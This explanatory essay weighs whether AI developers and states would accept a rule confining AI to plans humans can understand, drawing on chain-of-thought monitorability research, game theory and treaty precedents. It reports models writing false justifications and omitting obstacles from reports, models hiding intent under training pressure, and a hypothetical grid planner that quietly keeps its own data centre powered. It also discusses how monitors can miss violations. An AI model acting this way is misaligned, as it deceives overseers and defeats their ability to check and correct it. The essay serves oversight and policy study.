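# Whether rival AI developers and states would agree to limit AI to plans humans can understand

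## What a rule limiting AI to understandable plans would require

A legibility rule would allow an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act only on plans that humans can understand. A plan here is an advance description of the steps the system proposes to take. It is legible to the degree that a competent human can follow it, see why it should work and foresee its main effects. Rival developers and states have made no known agreement to adopt such a rule. Developers do discuss the related but separate question of whether to keep their models' written reasoning readable.

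A hypothetical example shows what the rule would involve. The operator of a regional power grid asks an AI system how to reduce the risk of blackouts before winter. The system proposes opening some lines and closing others, moving reserve capacity from two plants in the north to batteries near the main city, and changing the settings at which protective relays disconnect equipment. It can make all these changes itself through the control-room software, and the engineers on duty must decide whether to let it.

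### Plan, reasoning and action

The engineers could ask for a plan they can read, for readable reasoning behind the plan, or for assurance that the system's actions will match the plan. An AI system can supply any one of these without the others. They are easy to treat as one thing because a careful human colleague normally supplies all three together.

Suppose the plan is a clear list of forty switching operations, each with its purpose and its expected effect on the load. The engineers can follow it and run it through their own simulator, but they may still not know how the system arrived at it. Often they don't need to, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But it matters if the plan serves a purpose that the engineers would reject and that their simulator does not test for. For example, the new relay settings might make the data centre that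 hosts the AI system the last site to lose power.

Suppose the system writes a hundred pages of reasoning in plain English, ending with a file of 20,000 settings to be changed in a fixed order within a few seconds. An engineer can read all of the reasoning and still not understand the plan well enough to say what the grid will do halfway through the changes.

A model's written reasoning can also be readable but misstate why the model chose its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong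 answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. The grid system might likewise write that it chose a switching order for stability when it actually chose it because a note in the operator's files said the manager favoured that option.

The system's actions have to be checked separately from its plan, because it may present a good plan and then depart from it, or meet an obstacle and leave it out of the report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists separate tests for models that conceal or misrepresent obstacles and for agents that take destructive steps or exceed their permissions. A model can do worse on one kind of test without doing worse on the others. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models (the safety document that accompanies a release), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they performed much like the earlier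 GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If a system did this, engineers who had approved a sound plan would not learn that one of the relays had failed to respond. Checking that the system followed its plan is not enough either, because it could execute all 20,000 settings exactly as listed without anyone having understood them.

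A legibility rule, as defined above, applies to the plan. It has very little value unless the AI's actions match the plan the engineers approved. The rule doesn't strictly require readable reasoning, but that reasoning is useful as evidence about things a plan can leave out, above all its purpose.

### Where the rule would apply in an open agency

People usually picture an advanced AI system as a single agent that forms a plan internally and then acts on it. Such an agent may produce no plan that anyone can read. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes using different systems to generate plans, assess them and carry them out. Models that generate text or designs produce several competing plans on request. Other models, independent of the planners, compare and criticise the plans to help people choose one. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within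 a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitor the results and prompt revisions.

For the grid, the critics might discard nine of a dozen candidate reorganisations, leaving the engineers to study the other three and choose one. A separate controller would then perform four switching operations at a time, and a monitor would compare the measured loads with the forecast before the next four. The legibility rule would apply when the chosen plan is handed to the controller, which would receive nothing that the engineers had not understood.

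The arrangement helps because a plan that passes from one system to another has to exist outside the planner, but people may still be unable to read it. Drexler says that other components must be able to interpret a plan description as actions, and that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". The file of 20,000 settings would easily meet the first requirement. He also writes that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". Rejecting them is good practice under his model, but a legibility rule would make it compulsory, even when the badly explained plan is the best one available.

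Readers of Drexler's essay doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough to compete. One defender replied that the planning for a very complex task may involve terabytes of machine instructions, which humans cannot check, so other AI systems must check them. That answer works for open agencies, which can accept a plan that AI critics approve but no human can follow. A legibility rule would forbid such a plan unless the critics could also explain it well enough for the engineers to judge.

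Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for people to review them. Drexler thinks single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving, and recommends open agencies for projects like building a factory or developing a drug. A power grid involves both kinds of task. Engineers can spend a week reviewing a plan to reorganise the grid, but a protective relay has to trip in a fraction of a second. A workable rule would probably require engineers to approve the relay's settings in advance, but not each trip.

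Drexler notes that arbitrarily capable systems could fill any of the separate roles. But a capable planner could write a clear plan with a hidden purpose, so the engineers would want some insight into how it reached the plan. Their best source for that at present is the planner's written reasoning.

### Chain of thought and latent reasoning

Nearly all leading AI models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The largest current models have around 100 layers, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each pass through the stack produces one word or piece of a word. If a problem needs more successive steps of calculation than the stack has layers, one pass cannot solve it. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input on the next pass. The text they write before they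 answer or act is called their chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival laboratories, explains that a model's written reasoning matters for oversight because of how transformers are built. Information inside the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through text the model has already written. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform roughly 100 successive steps before the result has to pass through the text, and a chain of 10,000 steps must pass through it about a hundred times. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning has to appear in writing. By default people can read it, because models learn from human text to use words much as humans do.

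Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning and merely tending to. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to, and training could remove that habit. Even on hard tasks, the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. For example, working out a safe order for forty switching operations probably takes more steps than a model can do in one pass, but it might be able to decide to favour a particular data centre without writing anything down.

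Latent reasoning, also called "neuralese", is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it as text. Every model does some of it in each pass. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported evidence that some systems could benefit from doing more, because moving from numbers to the narrower space of words can slow a system down. A developer can allow more by sending the numbers from a late layer back to an earlier one without producing a word in between. If a block of 100 layers runs twice before the model writes anything, the longest unwritten chain grows from about 100 steps to about 200. Researchers call a measure of this length opaque serial depth.

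In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used such a technique, called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. The method is commercially attractive because it needs less computing power for each prompt, and many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, observed that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence and that, if this figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also describes the looping as bounded, though a step towards more opaque reasoning. The introductory article *What is neuralese?*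 points out that if models stopped passing their reasoning through words, overseers could no longer read a model's intent and would have to judge it by its behaviour.

A system that reasoned entirely in numbers could still give the engineers a plan they could understand, with forty clear steps and the evidence for each.

### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a system's reasoning and actions what it is doing or is about to do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures an agent's monitorability by how well an overseer can catch it misbehaving. The overseer is often another language model. So a grid system could be highly monitorable, with an automated monitor that reliably stopped sabotage, even if the engineers understood almost nothing of its plans.

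There is good evidence that reading the chain of thought helps monitors, though not in every case. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper that accompanies OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions in practical settings, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. In a later simulation by the UK institute, however, which Exame also reports, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result deserves limited weight. But it is consistent with the worry that a plausible account can make a checker less vigilant.

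Monitoring only the reasoning would also be a mistake. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that an agent whose actions nobody monitors could do harm in an obvious way that takes little reasoning and so leaves little evidence in the text.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of their misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accordingly advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. A legibility rule faces a similar problem. If developers train a planner to win the engineers' approval, it may learn to write persuasive plans instead of sound ones. The engineers can, however,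 test a plan against a model of the grid, a check that someone reading a chain of thought lacks.

Developers now rely on being able to read models' reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to depend on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two imperfect proxies for monitorability, what models can do without a chain of thought and how far they can control its contents, and concluded that larger and more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues likewise found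 that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening in their tests, some faster than they had expected.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three of the test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers therefore have some choice about whether reasoning stays readable, which is why readable reasoning is the closest thing to a legibility rule that they now discuss. A company could give it up for better performance, and might promise not to.

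### Who bears the cost of restraint

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the difficulty as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer may fail to do so for fear that competitors will overtake it. They call the net cost of keeping a model monitorable the "monitorability tax". Similarly, the legibility cost of a legibility rule is the performance, money or time lost by obeying it.

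Suppose two companies sell planning systems to grid operators. One offers only plans that engineers can follow, so it discards a cheaper plan because nobody can explain why it works. The other sells the cheaper plan and wins the contract. The careful company bears that loss alone, but if opaque planning one day causes a blackout across several connected grids, the harm will reach operators who never bought it. A state that restrains its own developers while a rival state does not is in much the same position as the careful company.

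The problem remains even when people agree about the danger. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had co-written the 2025 joint paper. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", which implies that a company might abandon restraint just because it believes, even wrongly, that a rival already has.

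There are five main views of how rivals would respond to a rule limiting AI to plans humans can understand. The most pessimistic is that they would refuse the rule, or accept it and then break it, because each gains by doing so. Another is that they would accept a rule that bound all of them, because they object only to being restrained when their rivals are not. Some expect buyers and courts to reward understandable systems, so that the companies that build them get some of the benefit. Others expect a single large market, such as the European Union, to impose the rule on everyone who wants to sell there. The last view is that governments will want understandable AI because they do not want to depend on systems they cannot control.

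## The case that rivals would refuse or break the rule

A company that loses a grid contract because it sells only plans that engineers can follow can start selling plans they can't follow. On the pessimistic view, every developer in that position would do so, even after promising not to, because opaque AI (AI that acts on plans people cannot follow) is more profitable whatever its rivals do. The company takes customers from rivals if they keep the rule, and at least keeps its own customers if they break it.

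The danger of opaque AI may not stop rivals from refusing or breaking the rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt every racer equally, so that harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. A higher risk of catastrophe therefore deters no one in the model, and it enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which racers deploy early even though they expect a net loss.

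States may face the same pressure. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, from the American research institute RAND) begins with a single encounter between the United States and China. In that encounter, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each country to sabotage the other.

A legibility rule would also be easy to break secretly. The vendor of the grid system could attach a clear two-page summary to its file of 20,000 settings and call the summary the plan. An inspector would have to understand the file to see what the summary left out.

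Developers already seem to feel a similar temptation to give up readable reasoning. Redwood Research wrote in September 2026 that companies were beginning to explore designs that use more latent reasoning or in which agents send one another internal numbers instead of text. This is only indirect evidence about a legibility rule, because that rule applies to plans.

### A game with two developers

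A simple game helps show when the pessimistic argument works. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to keep the legibility rule or use opaque AI, without knowing what the other will choose. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one uses opaque AI, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If at least one uses opaque AI, each developer also bears an expected loss D from accidents and other harm.

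| | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one uses opaque AI | 6 for that developer, 0 for its rival | 4 for that developer, −2 for its rival |
| Both use opaque AI | 3 each | 1 each |

When D is 2, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with opaque AI whatever its rival does, getting 6 instead of 5 if the rival keeps the rule and 3 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Both therefore break the rule and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both kept it.

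When D is 4, a developer whose rival keeps the rule gets 5 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If the rival breaks the rule, the developer gets 1 by breaking it too and −2 by keeping it. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to keep the rule if the other does and to break it if the other does not. The outcome is stable whether both developers keep the rule or both break it.

The boundary lies at D = 3 because a developer that breaks the rule alone earns 8 instead of 5 but causes a loss of D that neither developer would otherwise suffer. So the developer gains overall if D is below 3, loses if D is above 3, and breaks even at exactly 3. But if the rival is going to use opaque AI anyway, the developer suffers D whatever it does, so D doesn't affect its decision. The cancelling argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore works in this game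 only when someone is certain to break the rule.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about superintelligence. Suppose a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. Rushing first then lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival would also rush, but raises it by forty if the rival would hold back. Carlsmith calls this a "stag hunt", another name for an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for much the same reason.

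The numbers in such games are only illustrations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects that case. It warns readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-state model to work out the cost thresholds at which racing or pausing serves a state's own interest. Which game real developers are playing depends on how D compares with the gain from being the only one to break the rule, and people have to estimate both.

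In an assurance game, two developers that both want the pact can still break it if they doubt each other. Keeping the rule costs a developer 3 in earnings whatever its rival does, and it avoids the loss D only if the rival keeps the rule too. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile only if D multiplied by the probability that the rival will keep it is more than 3. With D = 4, a developer must be more than 75% confident in its rival, so two developers that gave each other a two-in-three chance of keeping the rule would both use opaque AI. With D = 10, each would need only more than 30% confidence. This is why promises that depend on a rival's promise could help, and why Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will defect can make defection happen.

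### Detection and disagreement

With D = 2, a developer gains 1 by secretly breaking the rule while its rival keeps it. The expected penalty (the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty) must be more than 1 to deter this. If inspectors would catch one breach in four, the penalty must be more than 4.

An expected penalty between 1 and 3 deters a developer from cheating only if it trusts its rival to keep the rule. If it thinks the rival is cheating, it gains 3 by cheating too, so the expected penalty must be more than 3. A penalty between 1 and 3 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, while a larger one makes keeping the rule the better choice whatever the rival does. Inspectors' chance of catching a breach depends on what they can see of a rival's systems.

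Someone also has to impose the penalty. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, where a government can make a practice illegal and punish companies that continue it. No authority has comparable power over the United States and China. He suggests an international agreement might ultimately have to rely on the threat of attacks on data centres, by hacking or by force, which would risk war.

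Developers may also disagree about D. Suppose D is 4 and company A knows this, but company B thinks it is 1. B expects 7 if it alone breaks the rule and 5 if both keep it, so it plans to break the rule. If A can predict this, it will break the rule too, since it prefers 1 to −2. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 5, even though the danger was great enough to make keeping the rule worthwhile.

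B might still sign an agreement, because it thinks each company would get 5 if both kept the rule and 4 if both broke it. But B would keep its word only if the expected penalty for breaking it were more than 2. If B thought D was zero, it would gain nothing from the pact, and even a small cost of inspections would be a reason to refuse. The deal would also fail if A merely suspected B of holding such a view and put the chance of B's compliance below 75%.

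The two grid vendors could easily disagree about how dangerous opaque plans are. One might honestly believe that such plans will sooner or later cause a blackout across several countries, while the other just as honestly believes its simulator would catch any dangerous plan. Carlsmith observes that a party that doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead regardless and not want a deal in which everyone slows down, in which case it is playing neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

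Many formal models leave out the possibility that rivals have different information or see the risks differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that two countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. In its model, when the perceived risk is larger than the advantage of being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The paper concludes that incentives will favour speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Publishing evidence about failures of opaque AI might therefore help a pact as much as increasing the penalties for breaking it.

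### The race model

The game above has only two developers, each with two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams, each of which decides how much safety to give up. Following a legibility rule would be one of the precautions a team could drop.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. The smaller µ is, the closer the teams are in ability, and the more easily a team can win by cutting safety.

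The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

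Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, which measures how much ability matters. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety and e is the hostility between teams. But the team also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the figure is above 1. They therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they are more hostile, or when ability matters less.

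The formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

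Knowledge of capability also increases the danger. Teams are always at least as safe when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, as when they know more. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of hostility between teams, up to complete safety. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. However, when hostility is low and ability matters little, teams can be safer if they know one another's capability than if each knows only its own.

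Inspectors checking whether an AI's plans are understandable might also learn how capable it is. That could be a problem, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams racing to build AI can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But the model doesn't cover knowledge of whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The teams in the model also choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does later.

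Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time in response to each other. They find that secrecy is harmful. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A legibility rule may be safest if inspectors report breaches quickly and reveal as little as possible about capability.

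### Followers and downloadable models

The leaders are currently not far ahead of their followers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Epoch measured the lag on each day by counting back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of many tests, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

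The lag is six months if an open-weight model must score higher to count as having caught up. Epoch adds that the real lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

Results on hacking and defending computer systems are similar. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models will always be catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable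 tasks possible.

That argument assumes that the leaders keep moving at full speed. If a legibility rule set its signatories back by more than four to six months of progress, followers that ignored it could match or overtake them. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, which shares an author with Delaney and colleagues' paper, includes a guess that unreadable reasoning would probably win out if it were more than about three times as efficient as readable reasoning.

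A complete pause would give followers an even better chance to catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI systems did more of the research. A legibility rule would let signatories keep improving, so they would probably lose their lead more slowly than under a pause.

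Outsiders can also weaken a pact before they catch up. Suppose two signatories face a loss of D = 4, and a third developer uses opaque AI regardless. If any use of opaque AI causes the whole loss, the signatories suffer it even if they keep the rule, so by staying in the pact they only forgo earnings.

The threat is smaller if the harm depends on how powerful the opaque system is. Suppose the outsider's weaker AI causes a loss of 0.5 and a signatory's stronger AI would add another 3.5. A signatory that broke the rule would gain 3 but lose 3.5, so it would still be worse off. A pact among the leading developers could therefore survive some weak outsiders, though probably not for long if those outsiders were only a few months behind.

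For freely downloadable models, getting developers to agree would not be enough. An open-weight model need not be opaque, and its developer might supply software that asks a person to approve each plan. But users can modify the model and remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A grid operator could connect a downloaded model directly to its controls and leave out the approval step. The developer cannot recall the copies, so enforcement would have to reach the people who use them. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

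### What might make restraint pay

The two-developer game is played once, but real developers meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other for breaking the rule. Suppose D is 2 and each developer keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then uses opaque AI permanently. A developer that breaks the rule gets 6 instead of 5 in the first round, then 3 instead of 5 in every later round. Breaking the rule gains a developer nothing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If its rival takes four rounds to notice, that threshold rises to about three quarters.

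Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of future racing can make profit-seeking firms hold back without government intervention. In their model, the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety work, which advances at a fixed rate. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. Faster progress in safety and greater concern for future profits favour restraint.

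Repeated dealings deter cheating best when a breach brings only a temporary advantage. Grid operators renew their contracts, so a vendor that cheats this year can expect its rival to respond at the next renewal. If a developer or state thinks opaque AI will give it a permanent lead, it has little reason to care how rivals will respond later.

A developer may also suffer more than its rivals when it cannot control its own opaque AI. In the game, D falls equally on both players, whoever caused it, but a company usually runs its new systems in its own offices first and has to answer to its customers when those systems fail. With D = 2, an additional loss of more than 1 for each player that uses opaque AI turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the additional loss is more than 3, a developer does better to keep the rule even when its rival breaks it. The additional loss works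 like a penalty, but nobody has to detect the breach or impose a fine.

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a government racing to build superintelligence would increase its own risk of losing control of the system, as well as the risks of war and of damage to liberal democracy. A government that believes this has good reason for restraint, but the earlier problem of disagreement applies here too. A developer confident that it can control its own opaque AI will not count the added risk of losing control.

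Buyers who value reliability would change the earnings of 8 and 2. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the race model, one reader suggests that developers have some incentive to make AI safe because it has to work in the real world. If such buyers move v units of earnings from a lone user of opaque AI to a rival that uses legible AI, then with D = 2, breaking the rule alone no longer raises a developer's earnings once v is more than 1, and keeping it is better in every case once v is more than 3. But a reliable system is not necessarily legible. A grid operator can count how often a system's plans fail, and if opaque plans fail less often than those its engineers can follow, an operator that cares only about reliability will buy the opaque system.

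## The case that rivals would accept a rule that binds them together

A developer may refuse to limit itself to plans humans can understand while its rival sells plans they can't, but be willing to accept the limit if its rival does too. In the two-developer game, both developers do better if both keep the rule than if both break it, but each does worst if it alone keeps the rule.

People inside the leading companies describe their position similarly. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. The signatories were worried about AI systems taking over AI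 research, so the statement is only indirect evidence about a legibility rule. But a company that can't slow down alone would probably object, for the same reason, to a legibility rule that held back only its own AI.

### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only when named rivals, or enough of them, make the same promise. Suppose companies A and B are the only two vendors of grid-planning systems, and A wants to offer B such a commitment. A would promise that its system will send no instruction to a grid's controls until the operator's engineers have understood and approved the plan, on the condition that B promises the same. In a larger market, A's promise could instead take effect once enough vendors have joined, such as vendors that together hold 80% of sales.

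The promise also needs a trigger. A might have it take effect on the thirtieth day after B signs the same text. Somebody has to confirm that B has signed and that the texts match, so both companies could lodge their promises with a standards body, which would announce the starting date. Until that date, A can keep selling opaque plans.

Finally, an exit clause sets out when A may stop following the rule. It might allow A to leave 60 days after an independent assessor finds that B has cheated, or when a vendor outside the pact wins a fifth of the market. Without one, A would be promising to follow the rule even while losing contracts to a rival that cheats. But if A can leave too easily, B has little reason to rely on A's promise.

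A conditional promise protects whoever signs early. In the game with D = 4, where D is the loss each developer suffers if anyone uses opaque AI, a developer that adopts the rule unconditionally gets −2 if its rival doesn't follow. If it has signed only a conditional promise, it can still use opaque AI and gets 1, the same as without signing. If both developers sign and comply, each gets 5. With D = 2, each gets 3 if only one signs and 5 if both sign and comply.

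Once both have signed, neither wants to cheat if D is 4. If D is 2, each still gains 1 by cheating secretly, so the promise needs verification.

Verification could matter even when D is 4, because a developer that underestimates the loss may sign without meaning to comply. If A suspects that B has done this, A may break the pact first.

The choice of threshold matters once there is a third vendor, C. Suppose each vendor earns 5 if all three make the same choice. If C alone uses opaque AI, it earns 9 and the others earn 3 each. Any use of opaque AI costs everyone D = 2. Suppose also that inspectors can stop signatories from cheating.

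If the pact starts when any two vendors sign, and A and B do so, C gets 7 by staying out and 5 by joining. It stays out, and A and B get 1 each, less than the 3 they would get with no pact. If the pact needs all three signatures, C gets 5 by signing and 3 by refusing, because its refusal leaves everyone using opaque AI. Requiring every signature therefore gives each vendor a reason to sign, but it also lets any one of them block the pact. If C thinks there is no loss when everyone uses opaque AI, it expects 5 either way and can demand a concession for signing.

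### Two treaty thresholds

Governments make conditional commitments when they write treaties that take effect only after enough states have ratified them (formally agreed to be bound). The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It did not require any particular country to ratify. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out costly.

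The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can enter into force only when each of 44 named states has ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

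The negotiators had a good reason to require ratification by the nuclear-armed states, since a test ban without them would do little. But they gave the same veto to states without nuclear weapons, such as Egypt.

A pact limiting AI to plans humans can understand should name only the parties whose absence would defeat it. For the rest, it could use a threshold based on their share of something that matters, such as sales of planning systems or the computing power used to run them. A small developer could not block such a pact, and the calculation would adjust as companies grew or shrank. The drafters would still have to watch companies only a few months behind the leaders, because one that is too small to count this year may be a serious competitor next year. A pact between states would need both the United States and China, because if either stayed out, the other's strongest rival would not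 be bound by the rule.

The success of the Montreal Protocol may not carry over to AI. Governments could count tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, and manufacturers developed substitutes. There is no comparable unit for how well humans can understand an AI's plans, and nobody yet knows whether understandable plans will become as cheap to produce as opaque ones.

### Promises to restrain and permissions to relax

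AI companies already mention their rivals in their safety policies, but often as a reason to do less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking few precautions when a rival is close.

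The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

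A permission to relax can deter a rival, which knows it will not be alone in cutting safeguards for long. But it cannot restore restraint that both companies have already abandoned. Suppose both grid vendors sell opaque plans, and each has a policy that lets it do so while the other does. Neither policy requires its owner to stop if the other stops. If each vendor instead promised to restrain itself if others did, both would have to change as soon as both had signed. A company might also use its permission because it wrongly believes that its rival has relaxed, so OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts is useful.

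*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, comes closer to a promise of restraint. It proposes three steps to slow progress in AI capabilities. First, Anthropic commits to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, regardless of what others do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

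Rivals answered within two days. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. He said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

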